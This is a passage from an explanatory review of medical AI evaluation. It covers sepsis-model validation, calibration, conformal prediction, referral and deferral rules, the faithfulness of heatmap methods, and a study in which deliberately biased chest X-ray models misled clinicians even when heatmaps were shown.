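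Two other studies show how much the accuracy figure depends on the method of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system near Boston. The researchers first counted each stay once, as most studies do, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. When the researchers instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after one goes off. With an eight-hour mute, the AUC was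 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained version of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Most of the other encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Sepsis is usually easy to rule out in those patients, which probably raised the overall AUC.

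| Where and how researchers tested version 2 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Four health systems, one result per encounter | 0.82–0.92 |
| Four health systems, every score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 |
| Tufts, one result per stay | 0.86 |
| Tufts, scores checked hour by hour, sepsis within 8 hours | 0.62 |
| Tufts, the same with alerts muted for 8 hours | 0.53 |
| Mass General Brigham, all encounters | 0.89 |
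| Mass General Brigham, admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 |

At Tufts, average accuracy also masked weaker performance in older patients. Among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. Of the patients without sepsis, about a third of those over 69 would have triggered an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. The problem lies more in relying on averages than in validation, since more detailed validation revealed it. But researchers can check only the groups they think to define, and a model may fail in others.

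### Verification instead of explanation

Some critics now want to replace explanations with a formal system of checks. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper with nearly 50 authors, including Ghassemi. They argue, much as Rudin does, that an explanation from a second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making claims about how it works. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which should rest on consistent and checkable results. They would reserve technical study of models for the people who build them.

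How well this works in practice depends on what a clinician can check. A radiologist can look at a boxed nodule and decide whether it is there, but a doctor with a sepsis alert cannot check a prediction about the next 12 hours. The doctor knows from certification only how often the alerts are correct, such as one time in eight. To decide about one patient, the doctor has to combine the alert with everything else they know, which is difficult without knowing which of that information is already included in the score.

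Babic, Cohen and Savulescu deny that understanding is enough for trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs that slightly lowers a patient's chances of getting an organ if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the system would trust it less. The example also helps their opponents, because people can object to the rule only if they know about it. Nobody would find it in outcome figures without comparing patients by the car they drove.

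### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of validation should reconsider if clinicians who see explanations catch more AI errors than clinicians who get the same advice without them, and do not reject more correct answers. A demanding test would use models that are consistently wrong about one group of patients. The case for explanations would also be stronger if a doctor noticed an odd explanation and so found a serious fault in a tool that had passed good trials and regular audits.

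Supporters of explanations should reconsider if trained clinicians who see faithful explanations catch no more errors than they do without them. That result would defeat the safety argument for explanations, but not the arguments about responsibility and consent. Supporters would also have less reason to worry about opaque tools if the tools stayed accurate when patients and equipment changed, or if audits reliably caught a decline before it harmed anyone. The evidence on the sepsis model does not yet provide that reassurance. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version, but Wong, Currey and colleagues knew of no published multicentre validation before their own in February 2026. Their study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

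## The case for showing uncertainty and referring doubtful cases

A validation study can show that one sepsis alert in eight is correct, but not which one. People who hold the third view think clinicians most need to know when to distrust a particular output. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical AI should be able to return "I don't know" and, for some patients, give no answer. They compare this with a doctor asking a colleague for a second opinion on an unusual case. They note that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

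A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals wanted to see the uncertainty behind a recommendation, slightly more than wanted to see the factors behind it. *CURE-AI* (2026) argues that the software should also connect the uncertainty number to an action, such as ordering a missing test or passing the case to a person.

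All of this requires a measure of uncertainty that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong.

### Calibration

Most models already produce a number between 0 and 1 for each possible diagnosis, and many tools display the highest one as a confidence score. Clinicians can take that score at face value only if it is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as:

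**P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1**

To check this, researchers group cases by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Here is an invented model tested on 1,000 patients:

| Predicted (average confidence) | Patients | Correct answers | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
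| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.4 percentage points, all of it overconfidence. Guo and colleagues also found overconfidence in the neural networks of their time. A small, older network's confidence scores were close to its accuracy, while those of a much deeper and more accurate network were far too high. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work reporting that some newer designs are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

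Overconfidence is often easy to correct. In temperature scaling, developers divide the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They choose this number using held-out cases. With two possible diagnoses, a raw score of 2.2 corresponds to 90% confidence. Dividing it by 2 gives 1.1, or 75%. The top diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues used a more flexible correction on models that identify people who have had a heart attack (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, 2026). Training had given extra weight to the rare positive cases, which left several models with calibration errors of 23 to 29 percentage points. The correction cut every model's error to 0.5 points or less.

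The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it does not detect poor calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. The second overestimated risk, and at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that calibration can fail when a model is moved to a hospital where the disease is rarer or more common. Even when a model is well calibrated, a stated confidence of 80% is an average, which could combine 95% accuracy in younger patients with 65% in older ones.

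### Disagreement among models

A single probability also does not show how much it depends on the particular patients in the training data. To measure this, Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart disease dataset and trained a model on each. Two patients had fairly similar predicted risks, 55% and 65%. But the standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, so the researchers would seek more information about the second patient before deciding.

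Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several neural networks, called an ensemble, and measuring how far their predictions differ. They usually train only a handful because training large networks takes a lot of computing power. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computing power because it uses a single network, which developers run many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time.

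Disagreement helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise in the case itself, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A blurred film may be compatible with two diagnoses however many films the model has learned from. The other is unfamiliarity, or epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data contained few similar patients. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, if *pᵢ* is the probability from model *i* and *p* is the average across the ensemble, then:

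**p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ**

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right reflects noise, and the second reflects disagreement. If four models all give a probability of 50%, the total is 0.25, and all of it is noise. If two models give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it comes from disagreement. A clinician who saw only "50%" could not tell these cases apart, although the second is a much stronger reason to ask a specialist who has seen such patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that most clinical systems merge both kinds of uncertainty into one score.

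### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the simplest version. Developers set aside *n* cases with known diagnoses that the model has not seen. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means a bad mistake. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k*, where α is the error rate they will accept and the result is rounded up:

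**k = (n + 1)(1 − α)**

With 99 held-out cases and an α of 0.10, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% for each new patient. If the model gives a skin lesion a 70% probability of being a mole, 20% of being a melanoma and 10% of being something else, the list is "mole or melanoma".

This works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have the lowest score of the 100, the highest, or any in between. There is therefore a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. In general:

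**1 − α ≤ P(true diagnosis is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)**

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce long or unhelpful lists. The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A tool whose lists were always right for A and never right for B would meet a 90% guarantee.

Real models show milder versions of this. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the method on seven skin conditions. The lists met the target overall, but they included the true diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack study, a 90% target produced 86% coverage for men and 82% for people over 60. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixed this,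 but it requires enough held-out cases from each group.

In small groups, setting a separate threshold for each group can lower coverage. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested ranges for future Alzheimer's measurements, again with a 90% target. Among patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, coverage was 86.7% with a shared threshold and 55.6% with a threshold set on that group alone. The group had too few held-out patients for its own threshold. A 90% target needs at least nine. With four, for example, even using the highest score as the threshold gives only 80% (4/5) coverage on average. When there are too few patients, the standard method makes the range infinitely wide, which avoids false assurance but is no use to a clinician.

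Conformal prediction is also a poor fit for yes-or-no questions, where the list for an uncertain patient is "disease or no disease". Such a list could trigger a referral, but the guarantee does not cover the patients who get a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool could meet a 90% target by listing both options for 90% of patients and giving the other 10% a single, wrong answer.

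### When to refer

A referral rule turns uncertainty into a decision. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a referral costs *c*, which covers the clinician's time and the mistakes clinicians make. If the model's top probability is *p*, the expected cost of giving the answer is 1 − *p*, so the tool should refer the patient when:

**1 − p > c**

A *c* of 0.25 treats one error as equal to four referrals. Under this rule, the invented model in the calibration table refers the 200 patients at 60% confidence, because the expected loss from answering is 0.40 per patient, which is above 0.25. It answers for the other 800, whose expected losses are 0.20 or 0.05. The referrals add 50 to the total loss and the errors among the other 800 patients add 165, for a total of 215. Answering for everyone would have produced a loss of 249.

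The tool should also have referred the patients for whom it reported 80% confidence, because its answers for them were right only 70% of the time. With corrected scores, it would have referred them, and the total cost would have been 200. Poor calibration therefore lost almost a third of the possible saving.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. It would accept a "benign" result at 90% confidence, even though one such patient in ten might have cancer. A hospital would probably want to weight a missed cancer much more heavily than a false alarm, which would mean referring many more of the patients the model classifies as healthy.

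### Learning to defer

A fixed referral cost also ignores the fact that clinicians are better at some cases than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that, if the aim is simply to make as few errors as possible, the best rule is to refer when:

**model's top probability ≤ probability that the clinician is right about this case**

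A tool following this rule would decide a case itself at 70% confidence if clinicians got such cases right only 60% of the time, and would refer a case at 90% confidence if clinicians got 95% of such cases right. If the rule also counted the clinician's time against referral, the tool would refer fewer cases.

To train a network to refer cases to a clinician, developers need past cases with both the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision. They add "refer" to the network's possible answers and reward it for choosing that answer on cases the clinician got right. The network learns to diagnose and refer at the same time, so its training can focus on the cases clinicians find hard.

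Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on a public collection of chest X-rays with a simulated expert, who was always right about X-rays showing support devices and right 70% of the time about the rest. They reasoned that patients with such devices may have a medical history that the doctor knows and the model does not. Across five findings, the best AUC for model and expert together was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than with a method that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately. The gains generally grew as the simulated expert's skill became more uneven, so the benefit in a hospital would depend on whether real radiologists have strengths and weaknesses that a model can predict.

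Doctors also differ from one another, so a rule trained on one radiologist's decisions may work poorly for another. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later versions that choose among several experts. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) instead trained models to predict which patients doctors would disagree about, since those patients may benefit most from a second opinion.

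### Confident errors

The main objection is that a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, especially if it relies on a shortcut. In Zech and colleagues' study, only 1.2% of films from one of the two hospitals showed pneumonia, a far lower rate than at the other. A model that ignored the lungs and gave every film its hospital's pneumonia rate would be perfectly calibrated on both hospitals' films, but it would give every patient with pneumonia at the first hospital a 98.8% chance of not having it.

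The other methods have the same weakness. Networks trained on the same films will probably learn the same shortcut, so an ensemble may agree on the wrong answer. The held-out cases in conformal prediction usually come from the same hospitals as the training data, where the shortcut works. Guo and colleagues state that calibration also assumes the training, validation and test cases come from the same distribution.

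A model can make confident errors even if it has not learned a shortcut. In Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray test, the findings were uncommon, so the model assigned very high confidence to its negative answers. A simpler method that used only the model's confidence therefore never referred a film that the model had called negative, even when the model had missed disease.

Supporters reply that a system should check whether a case is unfamiliar, separately from its confidence score. The software can measure how far a new image lies from the training images and refer it if the distance is too great. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs on MRI scans, which should give a warning if a patient's organs are mirrored. The same check could catch a badly taken image or one from a new type of scanner. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*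 lists both as cases where AI may give a reliable-looking answer without good reason. But the threshold is hard to set, because a strict one might refer every image from a new scanner even if the model reads them well.

A more serious limit is that many dangerous cases resemble the training data. The pneumonia models that rated asthmatics as low-risk had been trained on many patients with asthma, so a new patient with asthma would not have stood out. A change in how common a disease is can also go unnoticed. Mehrtens and colleagues took a set of tissue images on which conformal prediction had met its coverage target and changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. Coverage then fell short of the target, although every image came from the original test set. Checking images one at a time cannot detect such a change, so a hospital would have to compare the tool's answers with confirmed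 diagnoses across many patients.

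## Whether heatmaps show what the model used

A heatmap may reveal a shortcut that an uncertainty display misses, but only if it is faithful to the model.

### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Grad-CAM is one of the most popular ways to make heatmaps of medical images. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex.

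Suppose the model's score for pneumonia is *y*. The software first calculates the gradient of *y* at every cell of every feature map, which is how much the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map *Aₖ* to get one weight per map:

**αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)**

Next it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative total with zero:

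**heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))**

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image and adds colour.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.3. A cell where the maps contain 4 and 1 gets a total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so it lights up. A cell where they contain 1 and 5 gets −1.0, which becomes zero. The second cell contains evidence against pneumonia, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a cell that made no difference.

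The heatmap is coarse because the last layer's grid is small. The grid had 14 × 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell would cover 2.5 cm, so a 1 cm nodule would fill only part of one. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells, which makes the heatmap look more detailed than it is. Averaging the gradients also loses information, because a pattern that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another can end up with a weight near zero.

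LIME, which fits a simple formula around one patient's score, works on images by hiding parts of them. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of patches and records the model's score each time (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). It then estimates how much each patch contributed to the score and displays those that contributed most. LIME works with any model because it needs no access to the model's layers, but it has to run the model many times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

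LIME cannot show a cause that does not belong to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. A model that relied on the overall contrast of a chest film would pose the same problem. *LIMEcraft* (2021) adds that the explanation depends on how the software divides the image into patches, which noise can change.

### Disease, model and plausibility

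People who call a heatmap accurate may mean that it marks where the disease is, that it looks plausible to a clinician, or that it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used.

A heatmap can have some of these three properties without the others. For example, a model might detect pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, by recognising the tube that doctors insert to drain it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tube and miss much of the disease, and a radiologist might think the heatmap was broken. An unfaithful heatmap that happened to highlight the air would match the disease and look plausible, but it would hide the risk that the model would miss patients who have no tube yet, who most need the diagnosis.

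Researchers can test whether a heatmap matches the disease by comparing it with radiologists' outlines, and they can test whether it is plausible by asking clinicians. Faithfulness to the model is harder to test because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would look like.

### Randomising the model

One solution is to look for heatmaps that cannot be faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and gradually erased everything it had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. A heatmap that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned.

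The heatmaps from Grad-CAM changed, and so did those from the plain gradient method, which shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients, did not change. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. They compare such methods to an edge detector, a program that traces sharp boundaries in a picture without using any model. Its output looked much like some of the heatmaps, and a viewer who expects the object to matter can easily mistake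 a traced outline for an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results depend on the images. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to identify only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its heatmaps differed from those of a random network. In a picture with a single object, almost any method may highlight that object whatever the network has learned, which could explain the earlier failure.

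Passing such a test is also limited evidence, because a heatmap can change when the model changes and still be wrong about what the model used. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a more direct check on 2,510 photographs by hiding patches and measuring how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's heatmaps was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but still weak.

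In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers saw this as a strength, but it is also a warning for clinicians, because a heatmap can highlight exactly the right place for a diagnosis to which the model assigns almost no probability.

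### Tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They first measured how well each heatmap covered the diseased area without covering healthy tissue, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the disease. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to draw boxes around it.

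The researchers also averaged the radiologists' markings from other films into a single map and used it for every patient. This map uses nothing from the patient's own film, but it scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. XRAI scored significantly higher, but the other methods, including Grad-CAM, did not.

Next, the team randomised the network's weights. A heatmap method passed this test if the new heatmap resembled the original less than heatmaps of two different films resembled each other. The team also trained a second network in the same way on the same films and compared the two networks' heatmaps. A similarity above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a pass.

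| Method | Located disease better than the average map | Heatmap changed enough with random weights | Similar heatmap from a second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither disease | Both | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Both | Neither disease | Both |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither disease | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Integrated gradients | Neither disease | Neither disease | Neither disease |

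XRAI was the best method at locating disease, but it failed the faithfulness test because its heatmaps did not depend enough on what the network had learned. A hospital that chose a method by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines would still have picked it. Guided backpropagation passed the faithfulness test after failing on photographs, which supports the view that whether a method passes depends on the images and the threshold. But it located pneumonia about equally well whether the network was trained or random, so even its accurate heatmaps are weak evidence of what the model used.

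The comparison between two networks is harder to interpret because the networks may use different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Even so, a software update could change the heatmaps clinicians see without changing the diagnoses.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same films to show how closely experts agree. The main measure was overlap:

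**overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline**

The researchers also recorded a "hit" whenever the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places, as expected from a coarse grid. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM also located findings less well when the model was less confident, so heatmaps may be least helpful on doubtful films.

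The comparison included only films on which the model had correctly detected the finding. This was a fair test of the heatmap methods, but it does not show how heatmaps look when the model is wrong, which is when a clinician most needs them.

### When a heatmap misses the lesion

When a heatmap matches the disease poorly, the fault may lie with the heatmap method or with the model, and Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. Their model was very good at recognising films with support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Either Grad-CAM failed to show what the model used, or the model relied partly on something else in the film. Arun and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their results. A model may use clues outside the diseased area. For example, a chest tube can lie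 largely outside the outline of a pneumothorax, and signs that a patient is in hospital, such as a film from a portable machine, can help predict pneumonia.

A study of glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, suggests that when heatmaps miss the areas doctors examine, the cause is sometimes a weak model rather than a faulty heatmap. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that most heatmaps of glaucoma cases from the researchers' own dataset highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, which doctors also examine. On images from other sources, the models were less accurate and the heatmaps no longer matched the medical criteria. If those heatmaps were accurate, the models had stopped relying on the right features. However, the study notes that flaws in heatmap methods could produce the same result.

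### What clinicians' approval shows

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues showed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, Grad-CAM and LIME explanations of chest X-rays and CT scans. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. Some worried that LIME's greyed-out areas would hide important details, while 13 said Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read. Eleven said the explanations had increased their trust in AI, and 12 were unsure.

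The researchers defined confidence, one of their criteria, partly as how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's decision process. Clinicians cannot judge this by looking, because they see the scan and the heatmap but not the calculation. They can say whether a heatmap highlights the area they would have examined, but an unfaithful method can highlight that area too. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its heatmaps had not changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

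An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues seems to support viewers' judgement. They showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks that had labelled a photograph correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. But the networks also had different architectures, which can affect how a heatmap looks regardless of what the network has learned. The workers may have preferred the more accurate network's heatmaps for that reason.

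### Newer models and methods

All these tests used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many newer models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much the patches influence one another, a process called attention. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer designed to produce its own map of important patches. The maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's learned weights, so it passed the test that guided backpropagation failed on photographs.

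Grad-CAM has not become more precise on newer tasks. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who did not know which model had produced each map rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The new transformer's attention maps did better. But the radiologist judged how well the maps matched the disease, so this one reader's ratings don't show that the attention maps reflected what the model used more faithfully.

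Researchers now describe Grad-CAM more cautiously, though not always consistently. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) state that they did not interpret their heatmaps as causal explanations. But they also write that the heatmaps "allow us to verify" that the model uses biologically relevant features, which would be possible only if the heatmaps faithfully showed what the model used.

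### Uses for imperfect heatmaps

Defenders of heatmaps reply that an imperfect one can still help locate disease. Grad-CAM needs only films labelled with a diagnosis, whereas a network that outlines disease usually needs thousands of hand-drawn outlines. For consolidation and collapsed areas of lung, Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than the second group of radiologists did. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a tuberculosis screening tool, tried Grad-CAM and XRAI as a rough guide to where abnormalities were, but had no marked films to check the results against. When the goal is to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do so, and their scores support this recommendation.

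Software may also use information in a heatmap that a person would miss. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* produces a separate map for each brain lesion that a model marks. It cites earlier work in which measurements from such maps increased the share of marked lesions that were real. Heatmaps used this way can help catch AI errors without a clinician having to look at them.

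The evidence better supports using heatmaps to audit models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 photographs of each from an image search. It did well on other photographs from the search but was only 82% accurate in a later test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The team counted and found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training photographs, keeping the total the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps did not have to be precise, because the team could confirm the suspected fault in other ways.

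## Whether explanations expose a systematically biased model

A heatmap that highlights the collarbones gives a clinician a visible reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia, so if heatmaps can protect patients from a model's errors, they should do so in a case like this. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested such cases in a study published in JAMA in December 2023. They trained models to make a consistent mistake, showed clinicians heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the lungs, and measured whether the heatmaps reduced the harm to the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

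### Models with a known fault

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. Each vignette in the survey described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability of the lungs to keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. It included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes, so they gave three answers per vignette.

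According to The Hospitalist, clinicians read two vignettes without AI, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six AI vignettes, the predictions came from a standard model. In the other three, they came from a systematically biased model, which errs in a consistent direction for an identifiable group of patients. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps.

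The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how one of the biased models worked. The team trained it to predict age from chest X-rays, then presented its output to clinicians as the likelihood of pneumonia. Patients aged 80 or over therefore got a high pneumonia score whether or not they had it. On an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a clue to age. On an X-ray from a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covered part of the lung.

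Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious and had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the predictions. The design also avoids much of the usual doubt about whether a heatmap reflects what the model learned. The researchers had trained the model, so they knew what it had learned, and the heatmap matched. Because the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, it was unlikely to give the false reassurance that critics of heatmaps worry about most.

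### What happened to accuracy

Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of their answers right. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician gave nine answers on the three biased vignettes, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong answer per clinician. With heatmaps, the figure was about 0.8, or roughly one fewer wrong answer for every five clinicians. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, so the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients did not have.

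The heatmaps' estimated benefit was 2.3 points with the biased models and about 1.5 points with the standard one. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect bias, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased models, whose heatmaps highlighted bones. The similar gains look more like chance or a small general effect, perhaps from clinicians looking more closely at the film.

The 2.3-point difference has a 95% interval of −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps would recover nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost at the upper end, and add 2.7 points to the loss at the lower end. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", which is stronger than the results support. They found no clear protection, but they could not rule out a useful amount. Full protection looks unlikely, since even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four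 points below where they were without AI.

### How much bias cancels the benefit

A real tool is biased for some patients and sound for others. Suppose that a share *q* of patients resemble those in the biased vignettes and the rest resemble those in the standard ones. The average change in accuracy is then:

**(1 − q) × gain with the standard model − q × loss with the biased model**

This reaches zero when:

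**q = gain ÷ (gain + loss)**

Clinicians' average gains and losses would cancel out if bias affected about 20% of patients without explanations, or 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), and about 33% with explanations, or 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1). If bias affected a quarter of a hospital's patients, clinicians would lose about 0.7 points on average from predictions alone and gain about 1.0 point from predictions with heatmaps.

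Based on the point estimates, heatmaps let a hospital tolerate considerably more bias before the tool does net harm, but the estimates are too uncertain for a hospital to rely on this. The break-even share ranges from 3% to 42% without explanations and from 13% to 58% with them, depending on whether it is calculated from the least or most favourable ends of the intervals.

If bias affected only 10% of patients, a tool with heatmaps would raise overall accuracy by about 3 points, and the hospital would probably judge it a success. But accuracy for the affected 10%, who might all be over 80, would be 9.1 points lower than without the tool.

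### Why the heatmaps did so little

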